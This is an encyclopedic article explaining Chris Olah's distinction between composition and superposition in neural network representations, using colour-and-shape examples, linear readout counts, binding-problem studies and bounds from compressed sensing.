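# Chris Olah on composition and superposition in distributed representations

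## The note and the ambiguity it addresses

A distributed representation encodes an item as a pattern over several units of a neural network, and each unit helps represent several items. The idea is classic in neuroscience and artificial intelligence. In *Distributed Representations*, an informal note dated 4 May 2023, Chris Olah argued that the term covers two different things. In composition, a network represents an item through independent features that can recombine, such as colour and shape. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons, so features must share neurons. A network can do some of both, but Olah held that the two strategies compete, and that they differ in how well they support generalization and in what a later layer can easily read.

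Olah works at the AI company Anthropic on interpretability, the attempt to work out what the internal parts of trained networks compute. He wrote the note because people often asked the group there how its research on superposition related to distributed representations. He also had a practical motive. A layer of 100 neurons that are each either on or off has 2<sup>100</sup> possible states, far too many for anyone to inspect. If those states break down into independent features, a person can study the features one at a time.

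### Neurons, features and linear readout

An artificial neural network passes its input through successive layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron produces a number called its activation, which is always 0 or 1 in the note's examples. A layer's activation pattern is the list of its neurons' activations. The list can also be the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per neuron.

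A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "red" or "square". In the simplest arrangement, one neuron stands for one feature. More generally, a feature can correspond to a direction in the activation space, meaning a fixed ratio of activations across several neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which Olah co-wrote, gives a formula for this. If features 1 and 2 have directions W<sub>1</sub> and W<sub>2</sub> and are present with strengths x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>, the activation pattern is x<sub>1</sub>W<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>W<sub>2</sub>. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector. The vector for "king", minus the vector for "man", plus the vector for "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". Elhage and colleagues treat the general claim that networks represent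 features as directions as a hypothesis. They add that the features themselves are almost certainly complicated, non-linear functions of the input, and that only the step from features to activations is linear.

The definition of a feature is less settled. Elhage and colleagues considered several definitions and worked with one that describes a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They admitted that this definition was slightly circular.

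A linear readout is a weighted sum of activations, sometimes compared with a threshold. A neuron in the next layer begins by computing such a sum, so the next layer can use a feature in a single step if a linear readout can detect it. Otherwise, the network needs more layers to extract the feature.

### Two benefits under one name

In their 1986 chapter *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart contrasted distributed representations with local ones, in which each entity has its own unit. They claimed that the advantages of distributed representations include automatic generalization and efficient use of units, and they explained these two advantages quite differently.

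The case for efficiency rests on what they called coarse coding. Suppose a set of on-off units records the position of a dot. Each unit covers a zone of the space and switches on when the dot is inside it. Small zones that do not overlap give a local code. Large, overlapping zones are more accurate, because every position switches on many units and the combination is far more specific than any single unit. As the dot moves along a line, the pattern changes whenever it crosses the edge of a zone. The number of distinguishable positions along the line is therefore proportional to n·r<sup>k−1</sup>, where n is the number of units, r the radius of the zones and k the number of dimensions. Doubling the radius doubles the accuracy in a plane and multiplies it by 32 in a six-dimensional space.

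However, coarse coding works only when the features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. If many dots crowd together, each zone contains several, and the pattern no longer shows which combination of dots produced it.

A network with distributed representations generalizes because similar concepts share active units. When it learns that chimpanzees like onions, it adjusts the connections from the units that are active for "chimpanzee". Many of the same units are active for "gorilla", so its predictions about gorillas change too. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, it needs patterns with two parts to treat the taste as specific to chimpanzees, one part identical for all apes and one that differs between species. In Olah's vocabulary, this requirement is composition, because "ape" is a feature that recombines with others.

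Hinton and colleagues saw that the overlap causes harmful interference when a network has to remember a set of unrelated items, because what it learns about one item affects the others. A designer could prevent this entirely by giving the items orthogonal patterns (ones at right angles to each other), but that would also remove the generalization. Whether overlap helps or hurts therefore depends on whether the overlapping items have something in common.

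Both arguments also appear in Hinton's teaching slides, *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*. Hinton objects that local codes are very inefficient when the data have component parts, since a big yellow Volkswagen would need its own neuron. A few slides later, he says that an efficient code would have each binary neuron active half the time. Separate neurons for "big", "yellow" and "Volkswagen" would avoid the first problem but fall well short of this standard, because most things are not yellow and the "yellow" neuron is usually off.

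### From one spectrum to two dimensions

In 1989, the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe used a small set of coloured shapes to illustrate the range of possible codes. Olah describes four of Thorpe's examples: local, semi-local, semi-distributed and highly distributed. Judging by their names and neural activity, the codes seem to lie on a single scale. The local code uses one active neuron at a time and needs many neurons in total. The semi-local code uses two at a time and needs fewer. The highly distributed code sometimes has four active at once and needs the fewest.

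Olah, Elhage and their colleagues had already questioned this scale in September 2022, eight months before the note, in the related-work section of the *Toy Models* paper. They observed that "distributed representation" seems to mean different things to different neuroscientists, and gave the example of sixteen items, four shapes in four colours. A local code needs sixteen neurons, one for each item. A more distributed code could represent the independent features separately, with four neurons for shape and four for colour, or it could number the items in binary, which takes only four neurons, since 2<sup>4</sup> = 16. They linked the eight-neuron code to "decomposability", which means that a pattern can be broken down into features whose meanings don't depend on one another, and the four-neuron code to superposition. They saw the same ambiguity in deep learning and suspected that some influential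 early work there had used the term mainly to mean decomposability.

They also considered how often features occur together, which they had not found to be central in the neuroscience literature. An extremely dense code is tolerable if the network only ever has to represent one item at a time. Their example is reaching for one of several targets that are too far apart to reach at once. Neurons that encode spatial frequency, the fineness of detail in an image, may instead have to represent many frequencies at once, because white noise contains all of them.

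The distinction between composition and superposition was not new in 2023, but the note adds an argument about how the two are related. Olah arranges Thorpe's four codes along two dimensions instead of one, compares what a linear readout can extract from each, and argues that composition and superposition use the same limited set of activation patterns. Writers in the older literature sometimes credit distributed representations with both generalizing well and holding more features than there are neurons. If Olah is right, a network gets more of one only by giving up some of the other.

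Neither text takes up the binding problem. Hinton and colleagues had pointed out that if some units record a dot's horizontal position and others its vertical position, two dots shown together become ambiguous, because nothing indicates which horizontal value goes with which vertical one. The same happens when a red triangle and a blue square appear together in a code with separate colour and shape neurons. Elhage and colleagues mention the problem in a footnote but set it aside, treating such a scene as four features present at once.

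### Rotation without superposition

Olah sets aside one further sense of "distributed" as trivial. A representation can look distributed only because its features do not line up with individual neurons. For example, in a layer with two neurons, A and B, the feature "red" might add 1 to both neurons, while "square" subtracts 1 from A and adds 1 to B. Their directions, (1, 1) and (−1, 1), are at right angles.

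| Input | A | B | Readout for red, (A + B)/2 | Readout for square, (B − A)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Square only | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red and square | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Both neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to more than one feature. Neuron A is misleading on its own because its value is 0 both for a red square and when neither feature is present. Yet the two readouts recover both features exactly in every case. The code has two features in two dimensions and, apart from a change of scale, is an ordinary one-neuron-per-feature code rotated by 45 degrees. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that, in general, codes with orthogonal feature directions are equivalent for a linear readout, so a code can involve every neuron in every input and still have no superposition. Superposition would begin with a third feature,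 such as "large". A plane has no third direction at right angles to the other two, so the new feature would have to overlap with at least one of them.

Whether features line up with neurons depends partly on the layer. Many layers apply a non-linear function to each neuron separately, which distinguishes the neurons' axes from other directions and makes features more likely to align with them. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis. Word embeddings have no privileged basis, so a rotated arrangement is as natural there as any other. Olah ignores rotation in the note because it leaves the underlying geometry unchanged and because binary neurons cannot represent it. The rotated arrangement in the table, for example, needs the values −1 and 2, which binary neurons cannot take.

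### Earlier statements of the distinction

Olah asked readers to treat the note like ideas a colleague shares informally, and warned that it could well contain mistakes. He thought it quite likely that researchers in neural coding or connectionism (the study of the mind through neural networks) had already distinguished composition from superposition, and he asked for references.

The philosopher Tim van Gelder is an obvious candidate, having put superposition at the centre of the subject more than thirty years earlier. In a doctoral dissertation, *Distributed Representation* (1989), van Gelder complained that nobody had given a general and systematic account of what distribution is, and proposed "semantic superposition", in which a single point in the space of representations stands for many contents at once. The LibreTexts textbook chapter *Local versus Distributed Representations* follows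 the argument as van Gelder restated it in 1991. Van Gelder required that the same resources represent different items, which can be true to a greater or lesser degree. Extending over many units is not enough, because a mental image spread across the cortex does that too, and it would be odd to call the image distributed in the connectionist sense.

Van Gelder's notion differs from Olah's and groups together codes that Olah wants to keep apart. Van Gelder asks whether contents share resources, while Olah compares the number of features with the number of neurons. In the eight-neuron code for coloured shapes, the "red" neuron helps to represent both a red square and a red circle. The textbook counts such shared features as superposition, but for Olah the code has none, since it has eight features and eight neurons. A Hopfield network, a type of memory network, stores all its memories in one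 set of connections, so they are superposed in van Gelder's sense. But LibreTexts puts its capacity at only about 0.18 memories per unit, so it has fewer features than neurons if each memory counts as a feature.

Michael Spratling criticized the old scale more directly. Spratling and Johnson (2004), in *Neural Coding Strategies and Mechanisms of Competition*, examined two criteria for telling local codes from distributed ones and found that both fail. The first is how many different stimuli a neuron responds to. A single bit in ASCII is on for several characters, which makes ASCII a standard example of a distributed code. But a "grandmother cell", the standard example of a local code, also responds to many stimuli, since each view of one's grandmother is a different one. The second criterion is how many neurons are active. A network with one neuron for each letter of the alphabet has one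 active neuron when shown one letter, so it counts as local. When shown two letters, it has two active neurons and counts as distributed, although the network has not changed. In a later commentary, *Local versus distributed*, Spratling (2005) called the two terms a poor description of neural coding and suggested that a better taxonomy might resolve some of the disputes.

The alphabet network is a case of composition without superposition. It undermines the number of active neurons as a measure, the same measure that makes Thorpe's codes look like points on a line. Spratling and Johnson drew a different conclusion from the network. They kept "local" and "distributed" as labels for how a network responds to a particular stimulus, and argued that one mechanism produces both.

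The chapter by Hinton and colleagues is probably the closest precedent among these works for the tension between the two strategies, as opposed to the distinction between them. They already tie sharing units to a limit on how many features can be present at once, with their rule that coarse coding breaks down when features crowd together.

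## Local, compositional and dense codes for coloured shapes

Let the sixteen coloured shapes be circles, squares, triangles and diamonds in red, blue, black and white. The local code gives each item its own neuron, the compositional code represents colour and shape separately, and the dense code gives each item a binary number. A linear readout selects a set of items if its weighted sum is above a threshold for every item in the set and for no other item. There are 2<sup>16</sup> = 65,536 possible sets, of which 1,820 contain exactly four items. The codes differ greatly in how many of these sets a readout can select when one item is present at a time.

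| Code | Neurons | Active neurons per item | Selectable sets, of 65,536 | Selectable groups of four, of 1,820 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | 1 | 65,536 | 1,820 |
| Compositional | 8 | 2 | 6,902 | 332 |
| Dense | 4 | 0 to 4 | 1,882 | 88 |

Olah compares the codes only in words. The counts are calculations from the definitions.

### The local code and the probe for "red"

To select a set of items from the local code, a readout gives a weight of 1 to the neurons for its members and 0 to the rest, with a threshold of ½. Olah's example is a later neuron that fires for black circles and white triangles but not for black triangles or white circles. The code can also represent several different items at once, since each activates its own neuron, but it cannot distinguish two red squares from one. This flexibility requires many neurons, and adding a fifth colour would take four more.

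It also complicates the use of linear probes, which researchers train on a network's activations to find out whether those activations contain some property. A probe for "red" would work perfectly on the local code by adding up the four neurons for red items, but Olah doubts that the code should count as having a "red" feature. He does not spell out why in the note. One reason is that a probe would work just as well for any set of items, even a red circle, a blue square, a black triangle and a white diamond, which have nothing in common, so we learn little about a particular set from a probe's success.

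A stricter test is whether the probe still works on cases unlike those in its training. Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues illustrate this in *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* (2024) with a decoder that is trained to distinguish shapes using only red stimuli, then tested on blue ones. For the sixteen items, one could train a probe to tell red from blue on circles and squares, then test it on triangles and diamonds. In the local code, the neurons for triangles and diamonds never fired during training, so the probe learned nothing about them and can only guess. In the compositional code, the probe still works because it learned to use the "red" and "blue" neurons, which respond to those colours whatever the shape.

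Fascianelli and colleagues applied the test to neurons in the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. Visual cues told the monkeys either to choose the same target as on the previous trial or to switch, and both monkeys did this equally well. While the cue was on the screen, a linear decoder could read the rule ("stay" or "switch") from the first monkey's neurons, but a decoder trained on some conditions performed at chance on the others. The same was true of "red" in the local code. The shape of the cue did carry over between conditions. In the second monkey, the rule carried over but the shape did not. The monkeys' reaction times differed in a corresponding way, which suggests that the stricter test detects something about how an animal does the task, though two monkeys are too few to establish this.

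### What the compositional code can and cannot select

In the compositional code, a readout for "red" uses the "red" neuron, so it works for red diamonds even if none appeared in training. Adding a fifth colour requires one more neuron, which combines with all four shapes immediately. It is still easy to select a single item such as a red square, because a readout can give weights of 1 to "red" and "square" and use a threshold of 1.5.

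No linear readout can make Olah's crossed selection, however. Let a readout give each colour neuron a weight a and each shape neuron a weight b, so that a black circle scores a<sub>black</sub> + b<sub>circle</sub>. The scores of the two items it should accept add up to

(a<sub>black</sub> + b<sub>circle</sub>) + (a<sub>white</sub> + b<sub>triangle</sub>),

and the scores of the two items it should reject add up to

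(a<sub>black</sub> + b<sub>triangle</sub>) + (a<sub>white</sub> + b<sub>circle</sub>).

The same four weights appear in both sums, so the sums are equal. If the readout accepts a black circle and a white triangle, each scores more than the threshold T, so their sum is more than 2T. If it rejects a white circle and a black triangle, each scores at most T, so their sum is at most 2T. Equal sums can't meet both conditions, so no choice of weights lets the readout accept the first pair and reject the second.

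This is a version of the exclusive-or (XOR) problem, and it is the only obstacle. A readout can select a set whenever, for any two colours, the shapes selected in one include all the shapes selected in the other. It can rank the shapes by how many colours they are selected in, starting with the highest number. Each item's score is the number of shapes selected in its colour minus its shape's rank, and the readout selects items that score zero or more. Of the 65,536 sets, 6,902 (about one in ten) meet the condition. They include the set of all items of any one colour, the set of all items of any one shape, and sets such as "red or square".

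A network can overcome the obstacle by adding a neuron for a particular combination. With a ninth neuron for "black circle", a readout can make the crossed selection using weights of 1 for "white" and "triangle", 2 for the new neuron, and a threshold of 1.5. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) recorded prefrontal neurons in two macaques as they learned a selection of this kind. The animals saw a colour and then a shape. A blue square or a green diamond predicted a reward, while a blue diamond or a green square did not. From the earliest stage of training, linear decoders could read the colour, the shape and the crossed combination from the neurons, which therefore already carried more than a compositional code of colour and shape. As the animals learned, colour and shape became harder to decode, but the combination did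 not.

### Two objects at once

The equality that rules out the crossed selection also causes the binding problem, in which a red circle with a blue square gives the same pattern as a red square with a blue circle. Another layer could help with the crossed selection, because the individual items still have different patterns, but no later layer can tell these two scenes apart, however complex it is. Seven scenes share this pattern if each item appears at most once. Two of them have two objects, four have three, and one has all four.

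Something similar happens in trained networks. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model that handles images and text, pictures of single letters in four shapes and four colours. They compared its representations of the sixteen items with two ideal patterns of similarity. In a compositional code, items that share a colour or shape should be somewhat similar, whereas in a code with a separate representation for each combination, they should be no more alike than any other pair. The correlation was 0.93 with the compositional pattern and 0.63 with the other. When the model searched for a target among many letters, its attention went mainly to distractors that shared one feature with the target.

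In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) attribute such errors to superposition. They gave CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, a picture of a red square and a green circle, along with the text "a green square". Heat maps of the image regions that contributed to the match highlighted both objects. They also found that pairs of features that shared more neurons were harder to separate in the model's output, although they call this correlation weak.

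The eight-neuron code produces the same error without superposition. A readout for "green square" that adds the "green" and "square" neurons gets 1 from the green circle and 1 from the red square, for a total of 2, the same as for a real green square. Composition alone is enough to explain the heat maps. The shared neurons are also weak evidence of superposition, because neurons in a rotated code without superposition also respond to several features.

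### Ways to represent which features belong together

*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) surveys ways a network could represent relations as well as features. It begins with the limits of addition. If a network represents a scene by adding a vector for a duck to a vector for a capybara, the sum is the same whichever animal is sitting on the other.

One solution is to give each object its own slot. If x and y are the vectors for two objects, the network can store Ax + By, where the matrices A and B transform the two vectors differently. In the simplest case, A copies the first object to one bank of eight neurons and B copies the second to another, using sixteen neurons in total. With suitable random matrices, the two copies can instead share neurons along nearly perpendicular directions, but a later layer then reads them with some error. Wattenberg and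 Viégas point out that this uses superposition to achieve composition. As a side effect, "red" has one direction in the first slot and another in the second. They call such duplicates echo features, and a method that searches for directions would count them separately.

Another solution is to take the outer product of the colour vector and the shape vector, which is a table of the products of every colour activation with every shape activation. With four colour neurons and four shape neurons, the table has sixteen cells, and a red square puts a 1 in the cell for "red" and "square" and a 0 in all the others. This is the same as the local code, and it solves the binding problem because the tables for several objects can be added together. However, it needs sixteen neurons, while the compositional code needs only eight.

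Methods called vector symbolic architectures are designed to avoid this drawback. Some compress the table into a shorter vector from which a network can approximately recover the parts. A version for binary vectors shuffles the entries of one vector and combines it with the other by exclusive-or. Anyone who knows one of the two vectors can then recover the other from the result, but the method needs extremely long vectors. According to Wattenberg and Viégas, the evidence that real networks use such schemes is mixed.

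Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, have a further option because they process a sequence of vectors, one for each piece of text or patch of an image. A vector can include a pointer, the position of a related vector. Alternatively, two vectors can carry matching identifiers, meaning that they nearly coincide in a particular subspace. The identifiers need not correspond to any property of the input, so a search for meaningful features might miss them.

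Vision-language models appear to use a mechanism like this. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) found that the models bind features using spatial indices that do not depend on what the object is, and traced binding errors to failures of these indices.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured how much information about binding an image model keeps. They showed crowded scenes of coloured shapes to DINOv2 and trained probes to identify the objects present. Knowing which colours and shapes appear in a scene still leaves some uncertainty about which objects are present, and they calculated how much of that the probes removed. Linear probes on the single vector that summarizes an image removed 0.8% of this uncertainty. Quadratic probes on the same vector, which can multiply activations together, removed 37.9%, and deeper networks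 removed 42.4%. A probe that could attend to the separate vectors for the image patches removed 94.1%.

The summary vector contains some binding information, since no probe could have recovered any from a purely compositional summary, but it is in a form that a linear readout can hardly use. Nearly all of the binding information is available across the patches, where different objects mostly occupy different vectors. Huang and colleagues caution that a probe shows what can be decoded, which may differ from what the model uses.

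A network can also avoid the problem by dealing with one object at a time. Haputhanthri and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL to point to each object in turn, by giving its coordinates, before answering. They compared it with a version trained to answer directly. After training on scenes with up to ten objects, the direct version fell to 0% accuracy when counting larger numbers, while the pointing version continued to do well. The pointing version keeps the advantages of compositional representations but needs more steps for each additional object.

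### The dense code

If the dense code assigns the patterns from 0000 to 1111 to the items arbitrarily, a single neuron has no useful meaning, because it is on for eight of the 16 items and those eight may have nothing in common. The item with the pattern 0000 is indistinguishable from an empty scene.

A readout can still select any single item by giving a weight of 1 to each neuron that is on for that item and −1 to each that is off, then setting the threshold ½ below the item's score. Every other pattern differs in at least one neuron, so it scores at least 1 less.

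Larger sets are much harder. The sixteen patterns are the corners of a four-dimensional cube, in which neighbouring corners differ in one neuron. Suppose that a readout selects exactly four corners, and start from the one with the highest score. Changing any neuron from there lowers the score or leaves it the same, and the effects of several changes add up. If the readout selects a corner two changes away, it must therefore also select both of the corners in between. That leaves two possibilities for the group:

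- **A face of the cube:** the starting corner, two of its neighbours and the corner that completes the square. The cube has 24 such faces.
- **A corner with three of its neighbours:** there are 16 corners and four ways to choose three neighbours, which makes 64 groups.

A readout can select each of these, which makes 88 of the 1,820 groups of four, or just under 5%. Each colour or shape, such as "red" or "square", is one group of four. With patterns assigned at random, each of the eight colours and shapes would have about a 5% chance of being selectable, and in most assignments none of them would be. This agrees with Olah's remark that a linear probe generally cannot pick out most colours or shapes from a dense code.

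A dense code also fails when two objects appear together. If their patterns are 0011 and 0101, the neurons that are on for either object form 0111, the pattern of a third item. Adding the activations does not help, because 0011 and 0101 sum to 0112, and so do 0001 and 0111. Olah notes that a dense code also generally cannot represent something in between, such as a purple square with rounded corners. Even with graded activations, the midpoint of 0011 and 0101 is also the midpoint of 0001 and 0111. In a compositional code, a purple square could be "square" with "red" and "blue" both half active.

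### The same patterns under different features

The sixteen patterns of the dense code can also form a compositional code, although Olah treats the dense code as maximal superposition and claims that maximal superposition is possible only without composition. For example, the first two neurons could encode colour, with red as 00, blue as 01, black as 10 and white as 11. The other two could encode shape, with circle as 00, triangle as 01, square as 10 and diamond as 11. The first neuron then means "black or white" and the third means "square or diamond". The four neurons are four binary features, and every combination of their values is a valid item. How much superposition the patterns involve therefore depends on what one counts as a feature.

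| What counts as a feature | Features in four neurons | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| The sixteen whole items | 16 | Maximal superposition, no composition |
| The four colours and four shapes | 8 | Some of each, as in Thorpe's semi-distributed code |
| The four binary properties | 4 | Full composition, no superposition |

Olah's claim does hold once the features are fixed. If the sixteen items are the features, single items use up all the patterns and leave none for a combination of two. Olah also notes that the dense code's features are whole items again, whereas the compositional code's features are colours and shapes. But we can't tell from the patterns alone which description is right. Elhage and colleagues similarly say that linearity depends on what one considers the features to be. Huang and colleagues say the same of the distinction between features and objects. "Human" can be a feature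 alongside "chimpanzee" and "gorilla", or an object whose features include "mammal" and "bipedal".

The way patterns are assigned to inputs can narrow the choice. With two neurons for colour and two for shape, each colour and each shape is a face of the cube, so a linear readout can select any one of them. A probe that learns to tell red from blue on circles and squares also works on triangles and diamonds, which it usually would not under an arbitrary assignment. The test by Fascianelli and colleagues can therefore show that "red" is a poor description of what a code represents, but it cannot supply a better one. Even under an arbitrary assignment, each neuron defines a property that a readout can detect in all eight items that have it. The only objection to this property is that those items have nothing else in common.

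The macaque study by Wójcik and colleagues shows that the best description can change with learning. The rewarded combinations of colour and shape form a crossed set, which no linear readout of a compositional code can select. But when the animals later met the same rule with new stimuli, their prefrontal neurons came to represent the new and familiar combinations along a shared direction, so "rewarded" was by then arguably a feature in its own right.

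## Why composition and superposition compete, and how sparsity lets them mix

Olah argues for a trade-off by counting activation patterns. A layer of m on-off neurons has 2<sup>m</sup> patterns. If n on-off features can combine freely, each of their 2<sup>n</sup> combinations needs its own pattern, so n cannot exceed m. Items that never occur together need only one pattern each, so the layer can represent 2<sup>m</sup> of them, or one fewer if one pattern represents an empty scene. For example, ten neurons can represent up to ten features that combine freely, or up to 1,024 items that never occur together.

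The argument assumes that a neuron has a limited number of distinguishable values. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) show more generally that if activations lie between −R and R, and only differences of at least δ can be told apart, a layer of m neurons has at most (1 + 2R/δ)<sup>m</sup> patterns. There would be no limit with perfect precision, because one neuron could hold any number of features in its decimal places. Elhage and colleagues describe a similar scheme, which rounds one number to a few levels and stores a second number in the gaps between them. They doubt that networks use such schemes much, since a network computes mostly with linear functions and would have to unpack the numbers first. So the practical limit for graded neurons is what a readout can recover.

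### When only a few features are active

Olah points out that compositional representations often use only a few features at a time, and that many features exclude one another. Combinations that rarely or never occur leave "holes", patterns the layer can use for additional features.

Sparsity can greatly reduce the number of neurons a layer needs. Suppose a layer has to represent 1,000 features, of which at most five are active at once. There are about 8.3 trillion ways to choose up to five features from 1,000. This is slightly less than 2<sup>43</sup>, so 43 on-off neurons have enough patterns to represent every combination. If any number of features could be active at once, the layer would need 1,000 neurons. More generally, if at most k of n features are active and k is much smaller than n, the number of neurons needed by this count grows roughly as k log(n/k).

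However, counting combinations does not show that a later layer could read the features. Numbering the 8.3 trillion combinations in binary would produce the dense code again, and a linear readout generally could not detect the individual features in it.

Thorpe's semi-distributed code shows that features can share neurons in a layer that is still readable. Olah describes it as having separate features for colour and shape, with the colours in superposition with one another and the shapes likewise. Each feature corresponds to a combination of neurons, such as A + B for "green" and D + E for "square". The code below is a similar constructed example, not Thorpe's own, and uses neurons A, B and C for colour and D, E and F for shape.

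| Pattern | Colour (A, B, C) | Shape (D, E, F) | Readout for the colour | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | Red | Square | A + B − C | 1.5 |
| 101 | Blue | Circle | A − B + C | 1.5 |
| 011 | Black | Triangle | −A + B + C | 1.5 |
| 111 | White | Diamond | A + B + C | 2.5 |

The code for a red square is 110110. Eight features share six neurons, and a threshold on a weighted sum of the neurons can detect each feature. The readout for "red" has to subtract C because A + B equals 2 for both red and white.

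This sharing loses nothing as long as only one item is present. With suitable weights on A, B and C and a suitable threshold, a readout can rank the four colours in any way that it could with four separate neurons. It can therefore select the same 6,902 sets of items as it can from the eight-neuron compositional code. But when two colours are present, their patterns together switch on all three neurons, so red with blue looks like white. Adding the activations doesn't fully solve this, because red, blue and black together give 222, twice the pattern for white. The eight-neuron code would at least show that red and blue were both present. The six-neuron code still lets any colour combine with any shape, but it no longer lets colours combine with each other.

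### Superposition in trained networks

A designer chose these patterns by hand. Elhage and colleagues tested whether training alone produces superposition. They generated artificial inputs with n features, each of which was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise had a random value between 0 and 1. A small network used a matrix W to compress the n values into m dimensions, then used W's transpose and an adjustable constant (a bias) for each feature to reconstruct them. One version had a linear output, and the other applied a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimized the squared error, with more weight on the features designated as important.

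Given five features and two dimensions, the ReLU network represented more features as they became sparser. When every feature was always active, the network gave the two most important features directions at right angles and ignored the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it represented four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

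The researchers saw the same progression with twenty features in five dimensions. The linear network always kept the five most important features, however sparse they were. The ReLU network also kept those five when features were dense, but as features became sparser it began to put them in superposition, starting with the less important ones. Eventually every feature shared its dimensions with others. An experiment with 80 features in 20 dimensions had much the same result.

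Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, two on-off features in one dimension. If the features have directions 1 and −1, the activation is x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>. A ReLU readout gets x<sub>1</sub> from the positive values and x<sub>2</sub> from the negative ones, and it fails only when both features are active and cancel out. If each is active independently with probability p, this happens with probability p<sup>2</sup> and produces two errors, so the expected error is 2p<sup>2</sup>. Storing one feature perfectly and always reporting the other as absent has an expected error of p, so sharing the dimension is better whenever p is below ½. At p = 0.01, the ReLU readout accounts for about 99% of the variance of each feature, while the best linear readout accounts for only half, however rare the features are. When Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity and relative importance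 of two features, they found that the best arrangement changed abruptly, which they compared to a phase change in physics.

A regular pentagon of directions of length 1 shows what the bias does. A single active feature gives a reading of 1 for itself, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and a bias of −0.31 removes the neighbours' readings but also reduces the correct one to 0.69. If two neighbouring features are active together, each reads 1 after the bias and the others read 0. If the two active features are not neighbours, their directions add up to a vector that points at the feature between them, so the network outputs that feature and neither of the active ones. This happens for half of the ten possible pairs, which is tolerable only if features are rarely active in pairs.

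### A fixed number or a fixed fraction

Olah's note and the *Toy Models* paper appear to disagree about how many features fit. Olah writes that if only a fixed number of features can be active together, the amount of superposition can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *Toy Models* concludes that the number of features grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions. Yet both rely on compressed sensing, which studies how to recover sparse vectors from a small number of measurements. A standard result in that field is that recovering a vector with n entries, k of them nonzero, requires a number of measurements m at least on the order of k log(n/k), which has the same form as the count above.

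The two conclusions differ because they hold different things fixed as n increases. If k stays the same, a small increase in m allows a large increase in n. By counting, 43 neurons are enough for 1,000 features with at most five active, and 86 neurons are enough for about 390,000. In the toy model, each feature instead has a fixed probability p of being active, so adding features also increases the number active at once. Replacing k with pn turns the bound into n·p·log(1/p), which is proportional to n. Recording whether a feature is active takes an average of 0.08 bits if it has a 1% chance of being active, so a layer of on-off neurons can hold about 12 such features per neuron, or about 88 if the chance is 0.1%. The number of features per neuron therefore increases with sparsity but not with the size of the layer. In experiments by Elhage and colleagues, doubling the number of dimensions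 likewise doubled the number of features the network learned.

Exponential growth therefore requires each new feature to be rarer than the earlier ones. In the example with five active features, the average feature would have to go from being active on at most 0.5% of inputs to about 0.001%. This may be possible in a language model. Elhage and colleagues note that such models contain information about people who probably come up less than once in a million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), and features that rare add very little to k. But they list how quickly features become rarer in real models as an open question, so neither growth rate can be assumed.

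### What a linear readout costs

The compressed-sensing result allows any decoding method, but the next layer of a network begins with weighted sums. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) separated two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation is the claim that features are directions. Linear accessibility is the claim that a weighted sum of activations can recover each feature's value to within some error ε. They asked how many neurons each requires to hold for every combination of at most k features with values between −1 and 1.

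On the order of k log(n/k) neurons are enough for linear representation alone. The decoder is basis pursuit, which finds the feature values with the smallest total absolute size among all those that would produce the observed activations. Under suitable conditions, this recovers the original values exactly. Because basis pursuit has to solve for all the features together, it can't be replaced by a separate weighted sum for each feature.

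Garg and colleagues proved that linear accessibility needs nearly k<sup>2</sup> log n neurons. To show that k<sup>2</sup> log n neurons are enough, they chose feature directions at random. With enough neurons, every pair of directions overlaps by less than ε/k, so k active features can disturb a reading by at most ε. Overlaps between random directions shrink only with the square root of the number of neurons, so keeping them below ε/k requires the number of neurons to grow with k<sup>2</sup>.

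It is harder to show that no other arrangement does much better, even if the readout for a feature uses a different direction from the feature itself. If a layer is too narrow, every large group of features contains a pair in which one disturbs the readout of the other by more than ε/k, so some readout has at least 2k features that disturb it this much. At least k of those shift the readout in the same direction, and an input with exactly k of these active produces an error larger than ε. This gives a lower bound on the layer's width of order (k<sup>2</sup>/log k) log(n/k).

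The table evaluates these expressions for a million features, using natural logarithms. The theorems omit constant factors, so the figures show how the requirements grow, not actual layer sizes.

| Expression | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient with nonlinear decoding: k log(n/k) | 115 | 921 |
| Necessary for linear readout: (k<sup>2</sup>/log k) log(n/k) | 500 | 20,000 |
| Sufficient for linear readout: k<sup>2</sup> log n | 1,382 | 138,155 |

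The constants matter a lot. For on-off features, a threshold can separate present from absent if the error is below ½, and the random construction then needs about 16k<sup>2</sup> log n neurons. With a million features, that is roughly 22,000 neurons for ten active features, or 45 features per neuron. For 100 active features it is 2.2 million, which is more than the million neurons needed to give each feature its own. The lower bound for k = 100 is also an extrapolation, because a step in the proof requires n to be larger than about 4k<sup>3</sup>, which is four million here.

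Garg and colleagues showed that the same lower bound applies to on-off features even with a bias and an activation function, although both helped in the toy models. A function such as ReLU never reverses the order of its inputs, so if its output is higher whenever a feature is present than whenever it is absent, the same must already have been true of the weighted sum.

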